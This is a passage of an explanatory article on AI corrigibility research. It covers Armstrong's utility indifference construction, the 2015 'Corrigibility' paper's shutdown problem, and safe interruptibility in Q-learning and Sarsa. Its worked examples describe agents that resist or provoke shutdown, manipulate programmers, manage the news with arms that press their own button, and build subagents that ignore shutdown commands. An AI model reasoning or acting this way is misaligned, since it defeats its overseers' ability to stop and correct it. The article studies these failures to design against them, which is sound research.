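# Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference proposal and his work on corrigibility and interruptibility

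## Making an AI indifferent to its own shutdown: the proposal of 2010 and its extension to changes of goal

Utility indifference is a method of adjusting an AI's goals so that the AI expects to do equally well whether or not a chosen event happens. Stuart Armstrong proposed it in 2010 at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, mainly with shutdown in mind. An AI made indifferent to shutdown gains nothing by stopping its operators from switching it off or by provoking them to do so. The proposal was an early formal contribution to the study of corrigibility, the disposition of an AI to tolerate or assist correction by its makers. Researchers later pursued the same aim for machines that learn by trial and error, under the name of safe interruptibility.

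### Why an AI would protect itself

The proposal concerns agents that maximise expected utility. A utility function assigns every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An action's expected utility is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability that the action leads to that outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it has a utility of 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected utility is 4, and the walker takes the umbrella.

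That recipe doesn't include survival, but the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that the agent would try to survive anyway. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, used the word "drives" for tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have unless their designers explicitly counteract them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference presentation of that paper, gave the example of a robot built only to play chess. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so its utility function gives a very low score to any action that lets this happen. An agent has the same kind of reason to protect its goals. If an agent that values books lets an arsonist change its goal to burning them, its future self will work against everything it now values.

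Omohundro allowed three exceptions: when a utility function refers to its own stored contents, when it is so large that storing it is a burden, and when an agent deters enemies by giving itself a desire for revenge. Otherwise the argument is meant to apply to almost any goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates it as a case of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different final goals will find the same intermediate goals useful, including survival and preserving their present goals.

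### The operator with the detonator

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) begins with an AI whose motives nobody fully understands. Someone sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow the AI up at the first hint that it is turning against people. The AI can plan around this by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before it defects, which is little extra work for a very intelligent system.

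Suppose instead that the AI valued destruction exactly as highly as successful defection. It would then have no reason to interfere with the detonator, since each extra step could fail. In an example from Armstrong's post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, defection fails 1 per cent of the time for reasons unrelated to the explosives, but 2 per cent of the time if the AI first neutralises the observer. An AI that ignores the explosives therefore defects without neutralising the observer, and the observer blows it up.

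Making the AI indifferent by writing the right number into its utility function by hand would require knowing what utility it assigns to defection. Armstrong remarked that anyone who knew this would set that utility to zero or minus infinity instead. Indifference is therefore of interest only if it works on a utility function that its makers can access but that is too complicated for them to understand.

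Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gave two reasons for changing the AI's values rather than making it believe that nobody will ever press the button. First, "the button will never be pushed" is a complicated concept that is hard to define in basic terms. Second, the method would give a potential superintelligence a false belief, with unpredictable and possibly dangerous results. A commenter on the LessWrong post noted that setting the AI's initial probability for a successful detonation to zero would produce the same behaviour. Armstrong agreed, but disliked this method because the AI might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs, and why.

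The same commenter doubted that the detonator story would end as described. An AI that disregards the explosives still faces other countermeasures, so it might keep looking cooperative until it could survive all of them. Armstrong conceded that the explosives might then make little difference, and called the example less than ideal. The objection seems right, because the method removes the AI's motive to interfere with one shutdown route but leaves every other motive for concealment.

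### The construction

The proposal relies on a random event, X. In the 2015 description, someone presses a button that sends a shutdown signal along a wire, where a random process either lets the signal through or blocks it. X = 1 if the signal gets through, which happens with probability p, and X = 0 if it does not. The designers need to define only this event for the AI, not "button", "operator" or "shutdown".

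A possible world is a complete history. Two worlds in which X occurs belong to the same group E if their histories match up to the moment of X. Within a group, the AI has done the same things and the operator has had the same suspicions before X, so the worlds differ only in how X comes out and in what follows. Each group splits into E1, the worlds where the signal gets through, and E0, those where it does not.

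Let u be the AI's original utility function. U(E1) is the average of u over the worlds in E1, weighted by their probabilities, and U(E0) is the same average over E0. The new utility function v equals u everywhere except in the worlds of E1, where

v = u − U(E1) + U(E0).

The amount added, −U(E1) + U(E0), is the compensatory term. It is constant across E1, so the average of v over E1 is U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0) = U(E0). On E0 nothing is added, so the average is also U(E0). The AI therefore expects the same value from either result.

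That equality must hold whatever the AI learns before X, and it does, because worlds with the same history up to X look identical until X happens. Any earlier observation rules out either all of them or none. Armstrong concluded that an agent maximising v makes the same decisions before X whatever the value of p. Designers can therefore set p as close to 1 as they like, so that the shutdown will almost certainly work, while the AI plans exactly as an unmodified AI would if it thought the signal could never get through. Adjusting E0 to match E1 instead would give an AI that acts as if every shutdown succeeded.

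Armstrong introduced grouping by history to fix a flaw that the philosopher Nick Bostrom found in his first method, which averaged over all the X = 1 worlds together and all the X = 0 worlds together. The LessWrong post gives Bostrom's counterexample, which has four equally likely worlds. Two have X = 0, with utilities 2 and 0, and two have X = 1, with utilities 0 and 0. The first method raises both X = 1 worlds to 1 so that the averages match. But if the AI then learns something that rules out the second world of each pair, the remaining utilities are 2 for X = 0 and 1 for X = 1, which gives the AI a reason to stop the signal. Suppose instead that the first world of each pair shares one history and the second world of each pair shares another. The corrected method then raises the first X = 1 world to 2 and leaves the second at 0, so the AI remains indifferent after the same discovery.

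It also answers another commenter, who asked whether an indifferent agent could buy a lottery ticket, arrange its own death if it loses, and so count every future as a win. The agent could not, because the ticket has already lost by the time the detonator fires. The group therefore contains only worlds with a losing ticket, and the compensatory term raises the value of dying to that of surviving with a losing ticket. The commenter accepted this.

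### A worked illustration

The following numbers are invented. Survival is worth 10 to the AI and destruction is worth 2. The operator is certain to press the button, the signal gets through with probability 0.99, and disarming the explosives beforehand reduces the AI's utility by 1.

| Action before the button press | Expected value under u | Expected value under v |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the explosives alone | 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 10 = 2.08 | 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 10 = 10 |
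| Disarm them | 10 − 1 = 9 | 9 |
| Dismantle them for a part worth 0.1 more than the work | 10.1 | 10.1 |

Under u the AI disarms the explosives, but under v it leaves them alone, because the compensatory term raises the utility of destruction from 2 to 10 and disarming would only waste effort. It would also gain nothing by changing the operator's mind or making the operator press sooner.

In the last row, though, the AI dismantles the explosives for a trivial gain, because they contain something useful and it places no value on their working. Armstrong acknowledged that an indifferent AI has no motive to protect the button and may dismantle it for raw materials, so designers must combine indifference with more active measures. An indifferent AI also has no motive to ask for shutdown when it should. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the usual requirement that an agent never cause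 its own shutdown request, because encouraging shutdown may be desirable when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. An indifferent agent would not encourage shutdown even then, unless its original goals already gave it a reason to.

### What could go wrong

Armstrong recommended a quantum measurement for X, or failing that a coin toss in a chaotic environment, for two reasons. The first is that p then stays constant. (Later work calls an event "riggable" if the agent can shift its probability.) The second is that if X were an ordinary uncertainty, the AI might discover in advance that the signal was certain to get through. Computing U(E0), an average over worlds it now considers impossible, would then mean dividing zero by zero, and what a real program would do at that point depends on how it was written. p should be very close to 1 but, for the same reason, not equal to it.

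A second difficulty is that people probably can't sort all possible worlds by their history. The AI would be much better at it, but giving it the job is risky, especially while it is improving itself and its model of the world. To reduce the problem, the AI can start with coarse groups and refine them later without breaking the equality, provided X is independent of everything before it. People who have a rough, readable version of the utility function can also check that, for any set of histories they can distinguish, the value given X = 1 equals the value given X = 0.

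Armstrong treated the correction as a filter that designers can place on top of any utility function. Applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. An AI that rewrites its own goals would plausibly replace one filtered utility function with another, since it loses nothing by its current utility function if it stays indifferent. The argument shows only that this is plausible, and there are possible exceptions. Someone might threaten to destroy every AI that has the filter, which would give the AI a reason to drop it. Or the AI might keep the filter and raise the value of defecting in worlds where X never occurs, which the filter does not affect. The LessWrong post adds that indifferent AIs have weaknesses that other AIs lack, so competition would not favour them.

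Commenters there also attacked the premise. One objected that an AI's utility calculation would be spread across a huge number of inputs and internal computations, not held in a separate piece of code that anyone could filter. Armstrong replied that the filter needs access to the utility function but not an understanding of it. That answers the complaint that anyone who could filter the function could equally well fix it, but not the complaint about access. The 2010 report assumes that designers can reach the function and change it.

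Armstrong also saw a use for the method in "Oracles", AIs that only answer questions. Each answer would pass through a process with a tiny chance of erasing it, and the Oracle would value the worlds where people read the answer the same as those where they do not. It would then gain nothing by manipulating its readers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) described a related design, in which the Oracle earns a reward only on the rare occasions when nobody sees its answer and an automatic system scores it.

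### From shutdown to changes of goal

Makers who find that they have given an AI the wrong goal would often rather replace the goal than shut the machine down. Omohundro's second point applies here, because an agent judges a proposed new goal by its current one. An agent that learns its values from people therefore has a reason to steer what they teach it, a problem Armstrong called "motivated value selection". It might choose whom to ask, phrase its questions to get the answer it prefers, or in extreme cases bribe and threaten people.

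The standard example is "Cake or Death", named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent is unsure whether it should bake cakes or kill people, and gives each possibility a probability of one half. It can make one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmers first, and will believe their answer.

Suppose the agent rates its future actions by its present, divided values. If it asks, half the time it will hear "cake" and bake one cake, which it now rates at 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The other half of the time it will hear "death" and cause three deaths, which it now rates at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The average is 1. If it causes three deaths without asking, the rating is 1.5, so it does not ask.

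The obvious fix is to have the agent rate each future action by the values it will hold when it acts. Asking is now worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks. But the problem returns if the agent can predict the answer. If it knows the programmers will say "cake", asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking keeps it uncertain and leads to three deaths, worth 1.5, so it again chooses to stay ignorant. If the options were three cakes or one death, it would scheme to get the programmers to say "cake".

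In the earlier post *Cake or death*, Armstrong had proposed ruling this out with a condition called "conservation of expected correctness", under which no action by the agent may change, on average, the probability it gives to any set of values being the right one. The 2015 paper showed that this was too weak. An agent that expects to hear "the moral option is the hard one" can satisfy the condition, because the message leaves cake and death equally likely to be the moral option. It can still prefer not to listen, because hearing the message cuts its expected utility from 1.5 to 1. The condition therefore has to hold given any fact, such as which option is easy. Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that meets this stronger condition, and suspected it might be too strict to be useful.

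Indifference offered a cruder way round. In what follows v stands for a new goal, no longer for the corrected utility of 2010. The agent is pursuing u when a signal arrives telling it to switch to v. As before the signal passes through a random process, which almost always lets it through (u→v) and very rarely blocks it for good (u→u). When the signal gets through, the agent's utility becomes

v − E(v|u→v) + E(u|u→u),

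plus any constants left over from earlier changes. E(v|u→v) is the amount of v the agent expects to achieve once it has switched. E(u|u→u) is the amount of u it would have expected to achieve had the switch failed. If those come to 40 and 10, say, the compensatory term is −30, and the switch leaves the agent expecting 40 − 30 = 10, exactly what it would have had without it.

Armstrong's LessWrong post *Proper value learning through indifference* explains the idea with an example about charity. A donor gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and thinks a pound to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. To make the donor indifferent to giving the £10 to Oxfam instead, someone else must give the foundation £9, because £9 plus a tenth of £10 is £10. Armstrong followed this example too literally in his first formula, which measured the loss from switching by the old goal. The formula failed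 even in the trivial case where the new goal is the old one with 10 subtracted from every outcome. The agent's behaviour would not change, so the formula gave no compensation, and the agent would have resisted the change to avoid a meaningless penalty of 10. Subtracting the expected value of the *new* goal removes the problem.

According to the theorem in the 2015 paper, such an agent acts as a pure u-maximiser before the change and a pure v-maximiser after it, and gains no utility by blocking or encouraging the change. Before the change, v and −E(v|u→v) cancel on average, leaving only E(u|u→u) for the agent to increase. The agent is therefore indifferent to which new goal it receives. It would gain nothing by tricking its programmers into giving it an easy one, because a goal that is easier to satisfy carries a larger deduction. The proof requires bounded utilities, or at least an agent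 that can achieve only a bounded amount of utility.

In a later note, *Indifference utility functions*, Armstrong wrote the whole arrangement as one fixed utility function. The agent's utility is u, unless someone presses the button and the change goes through, in which case it is v + C, where

C = E(u|Press, ¬(u→v)) − E(v|Press, u→v).

Here ¬(u→v) means that the change fails to go through.

Readers of the charity post worried that a saboteur could give the agent a new goal as easily as its makers could. Armstrong answered that the agent accepts only the changes its program specifies and resists all others, so preventing sabotage depends on specifying those changes well. The formula does not determine when goals ought to change, and the agent will follow the criteria it is given even if they are stupid.

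The agent also plans for u as though it would always have u, even when it knows that the switch is coming tomorrow. If it can gain a little for u today or more next week, it waits, even though by then it no longer values u. It will also sacrifice any amount of what it is about to value for a small gain in what it values now. An agent that makes paperclips today and will make staples tomorrow would melt down the staple factory for one more paperclip. Armstrong called this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", since indifference requires it, but granted that the behaviour might still be undesirable. He referred readers to "Corrigibility", a paper he wrote in the same period with Nate Soares and others, which examines this behaviour along with objections about managing the news and building subagents.

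## The 2015 paper "Corrigibility": what indifference achieves and where it fails

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) tests a variant of utility indifference mathematically. Armstrong wrote it with Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who all worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI released the paper in October 2014 (MIRI, *New paper*, 2014), ahead of a workshop on AI and ethics the following January.

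### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

"Corrigibility" defines an agent as corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and sets four minimum conditions. The agent must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report the breakage. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it rewrites itself or builds new systems, so it may create new agents only if they are corrigible too.

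Soares and colleagues argue that being unsure of its own goal is not enough to make an agent corrigible, even though its preferences would change as it learned. Their example is an agent whose task is to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. The programmers' mistake is in how they told the agent to work out the right behaviour, and the agent is not uncertain about that method.

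"Corrigibility" argues that penalties for deception or for blocking the button work no better. The agent would still have a reason to mislead its programmers, so it would look for methods that fall outside the penalised definition of "deception". The paper compares this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. A good design would give the agent no reason to look for such methods, and indifference is an attempt at such a design.

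To study the matter in miniature, the authors took the crudest form of correction, a button that makes the agent stop. The programmers supply a normal utility function, U_N, which is a first and possibly flawed attempt to state their goals. They also supply a shutdown utility function, U_S, which rewards shutting down. The shutdown problem is to combine these into a single function U that meets five desiderata:

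1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause the press.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands. (A subagent is a program or machine that the agent builds or starts.)
5. Otherwise it maximises U_N.

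Researchers still use the list. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) evaluates a new proposal against all five items and reports that it satisfies four directly and the remaining one, on subagents, with an extension. The philosopher Elliott Thornley uses a narrower version that has no item on subagents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* compares this version with the original.

### Why a fixed reward for shutdown fails

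In the model, the agent takes a first action, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then takes a second action. It knows how likely a press is after each possible first action, and its utility may depend on all three steps.

The simplest way to combine the two functions is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. The agent's behavior then depends on the size of the reward. In an example with invented numbers, the agent's default action is worth 10 under U_N if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is 0.5. The agent can also give up 1 unit of utility to manipulate its programmers, either lowering the chance of a press to 0.1 or raising it to 0.9.

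| First action | Chance of a press | Expected utility, reward 7 | Reward 9 | Reward 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Manipulate to prevent the press | 0.1 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| Manipulate to cause the press | 0.9 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 10.8 |

With a reward of 7 the agent prevents the press, and with a reward of 11 it causes the press. Comparing the rows gives the exact limits. For a reward c, the default yields 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c and prevention yields 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, so prevention is better when c is below 7.75. Causing the press yields 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c, which is better than the default when c is above 10.25. "Corrigibility" proves in Theorems 1 and 2 that such limits exist for any action that lowers or raises the chance of a press at some loss of utility.

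Too high a reward for shutdown is dangerous as well as inconvenient. People press a shutdown button when a machine misbehaves, so an agent that cannot reach the button may cause harm to get its programmers to press it.

Between 7.75 and 10.25 the agent leaves the button alone, but this safe range depends on the agent losing a lot by manipulating it. If the agent loses only 0.1, the range runs from 9.775 to 10.025, and as the loss approaches zero both ends approach 10, the amount the agent can get if nobody presses the button. The designers would therefore have to know that amount in advance, and it would have to stay the same. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent might begin balanced and then win the lottery, after which it expects more from carrying on than from shutting down and has a reason to resist. After a heavy loss it would have a reason to get itself shut down.

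### What the compensatory term achieves

The indifference method replaces the fixed reward with one that follows the agent's prospects. U equals U_N if there is no press. If there is one, and a₁ is the agent's first action, U equals

U_S + f(a₁), where f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press],

and both expectations assume that the agent has taken a₁. The term f(a₁) is the compensatory term. Its first part gives the agent everything it would have expected without a press, which removes the incentive to prevent one. The second part takes away what it expects to earn by shutting down, which removes the incentive to cause one. Armstrong's 2010 construction has the same form, but it balances the two results of a random event on the wire *after* the press, where this one balances a press against no press. That difference becomes important below.

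Suppose that in the illustration shutting down is worth 3 under U_S. The compensatory term is then 10 − 3 = 7 after the default action and 9 − 3 = 6 after either kind of manipulation. The default action is worth 10 and manipulation is worth 9 whether or not anyone presses the button, so the agent has no incentive to manipulate.

The definition isn't circular, even though f depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, which contains f. When the agent chooses its second action, f is already settled, so it adds the same amount to every option and can't affect which is best. Theorem 3 follows directly. An agent that sees the button pressed chooses its second action exactly as a U_S-maximiser would, and therefore shuts down.

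Theorem 4 states that the agent prefers whichever of any two first actions has the higher expected U_N given no press. The compensatory term makes expected utility after a press equal to E[U_N | no press], which is also its value without a press, so the probability of a press drops out of the calculation. The agent therefore won't give up any U_N just to change that probability. Theorem 5 states that before the observation, the agent acts exactly like a U_N-maximiser that believes nobody will press the button, and that if nobody does, it continues to maximise U_N.

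This falls further short of what the designers asked for than it first appears to. Theorem 4 rules out only manipulation that lowers expected U_N in the cases where the button isn't pressed, and the agent has some influence over which cases those are.

### Managing the news

The paper's example is a coin toss that is worth 10 under U_N if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches expects 5. It could instead build a tiny arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] would be 10, and by Theorem 4 the agent builds the arm. It would do so even if building the arm lowered U_N by up to 5.

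The arm doesn't affect the coin, which still lands tails half the time, but it does change the compensation. When the coin lands tails, the agent shuts down, and the compensatory term credits it with the value it would have expected without a press. The button now goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent receives the value of a win even though it lost.

The same reasoning applies to outcomes of any improbability, so the agent may take wild gambles and arrange for its own shutdown after all but the best results. Conversely, if an arm already presses the button on *heads*, the agent has an incentive to remove it. Soares and colleagues also describe more dangerous cases. If programmers were inclined to shut the agent down after something it regards as very good news, it would have an incentive to alter the programmers. An agent that can't reach its own button might commit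 itself to destructive acts after every disappointment, so that somebody else presses the button. The method therefore fails the conditions against preventing and causing the press, which Theorem 4 had seemed to guarantee.

"Corrigibility" compares this to evidential decision theory, which rates an action by the results an agent should expect on learning that it has taken that action, whether or not the action causes them. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". An agent that reasoned about causes would conclude that this particular coin would still have landed tails if nobody had pressed the button. Soares and colleagues thought such counterfactual reasoning might repair the fault, but left the details to future work.

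Neither the 2010 report nor the joint paper works through the coin example for Armstrong's original version, but the result follows from their definitions. The coin lands, the arm presses the button if the coin came up tails, and then the random process on the wire lets the signal through or blocks it. Armstrong grouped worlds by their history up to that random event, so any group in which the arm has pressed the button contains only tails. The compensatory term sets the value of shutdown equal to the value of a blocked signal after tails, which is 0. With the arm, the agent expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as by watching, so it won't build the arm if doing so lowers its expected utility at all.

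The lottery objection in the comments on *AI indifference through utility manipulation* anticipated the coin example by four years, and the commenter also posed a harder version. In it, the agent sets up a second program that plays the lottery at eleven o'clock and tries to kill the agent if the ticket loses. The agent then observes nothing until midnight, so the commenter argued that winning and losing worlds must belong to the same group. Armstrong's answer still held, because the groups depend on the history of the world, whether or not the agent has observed it.

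The protection lasts only while the agent cannot influence the random process. Armstrong let designers begin with coarse groups that mix different histories because he assumed the process was independent of everything before it. The agent would break that assumption if it could have the button pressed in every case and rig the wire to block the signal only after heads. In a group that mixes heads and tails, every blocked signal would then come with a win, and the compensatory term would raise the utility of the losing worlds to 10, so the agent would again be managing the news, this time through the wire instead of the button.

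The original version has a defect even when nobody can rig the process. The agent bets as if the process will always block the signal. Suppose the signal gets through 999 times in 1,000, and someone offers the agent a bet in which it gains 1 unit of utility if the process blocks the signal and loses 100 if the signal gets through. Under the agent's original utility function, the bet loses almost 100 units on average. Under the corrected one, the loss lowers the average value of the worlds where the signal gets through by 100, but the compensatory term adds the 100 back. The term also raises that average by 1 to match the worlds where the signal is blocked, which the bet has made better by 1. The agent therefore counts the bet as a certain gain of 1. It can collect only if somebody sends a signal, so it has an incentive to get its own button pressed.

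This too follows from the definitions. Armstrong had explained in the 2010 comments that the AI counts a reward promised for a blocked signal even when the signal gets through, and never counts a reward promised for the signal getting through. The joint paper acknowledges that Armstrong's version leads agents to take bad gambles, as if they had incorrect beliefs. The agent's beliefs stay accurate, as Armstrong intended, but anyone who knows how it was built can take its money as easily as if its beliefs were false.

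### Subagents that nobody can stop

The other failure concerns what the agent builds. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is about to start a construction project and will write the software for the heavy machinery. It could write software that safely halts the machinery when someone presses the shutdown button, but this would take a little extra time. In the example below, where the numbers are again invented, the extra time lowers U_N by 0.01, and machinery that keeps running after a press has a value of −1,000 under U_S.

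| Software | U_N without a press | U_S after a press | Compensatory term | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys shutdown commands | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Ignores shutdown commands | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent chooses the software that ignores shutdown commands, and considers itself better off for it even if the button is pressed. More generally, Theorem 6 shows that the agent prefers an action that is even slightly better under U_N, no matter how much worse it is under U_S. If the safe software were equally good under U_N, the agent would have no preference. The same applies when the agent rewrites its own code, so it would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to keep its shutdown behaviour.

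This fault seems hard to remove without also removing the indifference. The agent's only possible reason to avoid unstoppable machinery is the machinery's low value under U_S. But to stop the agent from favouring or avoiding a button press, the compensatory term has to subtract whatever the agent expects under U_S, which cancels that penalty too. An article on the wiki Arbital attributes the fault to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility, since anything that makes shutdown go worse increases the compensation. The article adds that an agent that ignored these later adjustments would disapprove of the compensatory terms its future versions use, and its preferences would be inconsistent over time.

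Soares and colleagues attribute the problem to a conflict between two of their own requirements. The agent must "otherwise" maximise U_N, and its subagents must obey shutdown commands. A true U_N-maximiser would choose the faster software, so an agent that behaves exactly like one until the shutdown button is pressed must choose it too. Someone therefore has to decide how much time and effort the agent should spend on keeping its creations stoppable. With no limit, the agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

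The published accounts differ on whether Armstrong's version has this fault. According to the joint paper, it "averts this particular failure mode". But in the 2015 paper on changes of goal, Armstrong writes that the main problems with indifference are that the agent might not preserve the machinery for updating its values, or might create subagents without it. His formula supports the second account. It subtracts the expected value of the new goal, so any damage the agent does to its prospects under that goal cancels out, as in the table. The joint paper's remark would make more sense if it referred to the coin example, which Armstrong's version handles.

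Armstrong suggested that "a small tweak" to the framework might resolve these problems, but did not specify the tweak there. Theorem 6 describes a case of sacrificing future value for a tiny present gain, which Armstrong defended as a requirement of indifference. If indifference requires such sacrifices, making the agent care about its subagents would be more than a small tweak, because it would mean giving up some of the indifference.

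### The authors' verdict

Soares and colleagues thought that perhaps no simple combination of U_N and U_S could meet all five desiderata. They considered news management easier to fix than the neglect of subagents, because that neglect seemed central to the balancing technique.

Even with a perfect way of combining the two functions, the programmers would still have to write U_S. A program on a single computer can save itself to disk and turn off the power, but what shutting down means is less clear for an agent that has half-built a tower. Halting every machine at once might endanger people nearby. Dismantling the tower first would keep parts of the agent running for hours or days, and an instruction to dispose of dangerous materials before stopping could be interpreted in ways nobody intended.

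The authors wanted a model simple enough to show how incentives to deceive and manipulate arise. They did not expect anyone to fit a real agent with this kind of shutdown button, and they expected the eventual theory of corrigibility to look nothing like a sum of two utility functions. They raised the possibility of abandoning utility maximisation but had no replacement for it, and they concluded that the shutdown problem did not yet have a corrigible solution.

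## "Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016): learners that do not learn to avoid interruption

The agents in the proposals of 2010 and 2015 start out knowing the likely results of their actions. Many machines have to learn these, often by reinforcement learning. The learner tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each step, and shifts towards actions that bring more reward over time. Its policy is its rule for picking an action in each situation. A policy's value is the total reward the agent can expect from following it, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

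Laurent Orseau, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Armstrong asked in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) what a reinforcement learner learns when people repeatedly interrupt it. In the shutdown problem, the designers may have given the agent the wrong goal. Orseau and Armstrong instead assumed that the reward function was correct, and worried that interruptions would distort what the agent learned from it. Armstrong's compensatory rewards had been a first attempt to remove the bias caused by a single interruption.

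"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important, so it earns a bigger reward. But it rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, someone has to shut it down and carry it in. The robot then earns nothing for the trip, so going out looks less rewarding than it would without interruptions. The robot may learn to stay indoors and sort boxes, although its designers never meant the interruptions to be part of the task.

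Deleting interrupted episodes from an agent's training data can lead the agent to be interrupted more often. The forum post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example in which one route is worth 1/2 and another 1/3, ignoring a discount that applies to both. The second route is worth 2/3 when it goes well, but it sometimes leads to a bad state. If people always interrupt the agent in that state and then delete the episode, the agent learns only from the successes. It then values the second route at 2/3 and chooses it over the first, so it is interrupted more often.

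### Interruption as a temporary change of policy

Orseau and Armstrong's solution was to treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, rather than as something that happens to the agent. The agent then seems to have "decided" to behave differently. The environment's rules stay the same, so the agent has nothing new to learn about them.

An interruption scheme has three parts:

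- The trigger I takes the history so far, h, and gives a number from 0 to 1 for whether to interrupt. It might respond to a sensor that finds the robot at the edge of a cliff, or to a signal from an operator.
- The bound θ_t, also between 0 and 1, limits the probability of interruption at step t.
- The interruption policy π_INT is what the agent follows once interrupted, such as backing away from the cliff or standing still.

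If π is the agent's own policy, the interruptible version chooses action a with probability

INT_θ(π)(a | h) = θ_t I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ_t I(h)) π(a | h).

I and θ belong to the agent and give the probability that it obeys a button press. They don't depend on how likely anyone is to press the button. θ has to start below 1 because an agent that always obeyed in some situation would never learn what its other actions there lead to. θ must rise towards 1 so that the button becomes reliable.

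Now let π* be the best policy for the environment without interruptions, and let V(h, π) be the value of following π from history h onwards. The agent's own policy π, which changes as it learns, is safely interruptible if for every trigger and every interruption policy there is some sequence θ_t rising to 1 such that

V(h_t, π*) − V(h_t, π) → 0 with probability 1,

where h_t is the history that the agent has produced *while people were interrupting it*. In words, if the interruptions stopped for good, the agent would eventually do as well from then on as an agent that had known the best policy all along.

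### Why the best interrupted behaviour fails the test

This differs from earning as much reward as possible. Orseau and Armstrong show the difference with an example that has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In state s1, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a gives a reward of 1 and moves it to s2. In s2, action a again gives a reward of 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which gives no reward.

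Without interruptions the agent should always take a, which is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Now suppose θ is at least 0.5. The first step still gives a reward of 1. The second gives a reward of 1 at most half the time, which adds at most 0.25 after discounting. All later steps together add at most 0.5. The total is therefore at most 1.75, which is less than the 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 the agent would get by taking b in s1 forever.

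An agent that counts the interruptions therefore chooses b and never enters s2, so nobody interrupts it. Even if people stopped interrupting, it would keep earning 1.8 indefinitely when it could earn 2. The example also shows a drawback of safe interruptibility, because an agent that passes the test keeps entering s2 and, as long as the interruptions continue, earns less than one that avoids them.

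### Q-learning, Sarsa and one changed term

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Each keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. After the agent takes a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the algorithm moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards a new one:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)]

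Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

In Q-learning, a′ ranges over all actions available in s′ and the update uses the best one, whereas in Sarsa a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. This makes Sarsa "on-policy" and Q-learning "off-policy", meaning that Q-learning can learn the best policy while following another.

In the two-state example, suppose the agent moves from s1 to s2 and an interruption forces it to take b. Q-learning values this move using the best action in s2, which is worth 2, so its estimate for a in s1 tends to 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Its estimate for b in s1 tends to 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so it keeps choosing a. Sarsa uses the value of the forced action instead. Once interruptions are almost certain, that action gives no reward and leads at best to a state worth 1.8, so a in s1 is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 1.8) = 1.45. Sarsa therefore learns to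 take b and stay out of s2.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Their fix, Safe Sarsa, changes only a′, the next action used in the update, which it draws from the agent's own policy even when an interruption has made the agent do something else. The update then no longer depends on θ, the interruption probability, and the Q-table converges to the same values as it would without interruptions.

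The proofs require a finite set of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. Interruptions make the last condition harder to meet. It can be met if the chance of a random exploratory action and the chance of ignoring an interruption both fall as 1/√n, where n counts the visits to a state. The chance of both together then falls as 1/n. Since the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent still tries every action infinitely often.

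### An ideal agent in any computable environment

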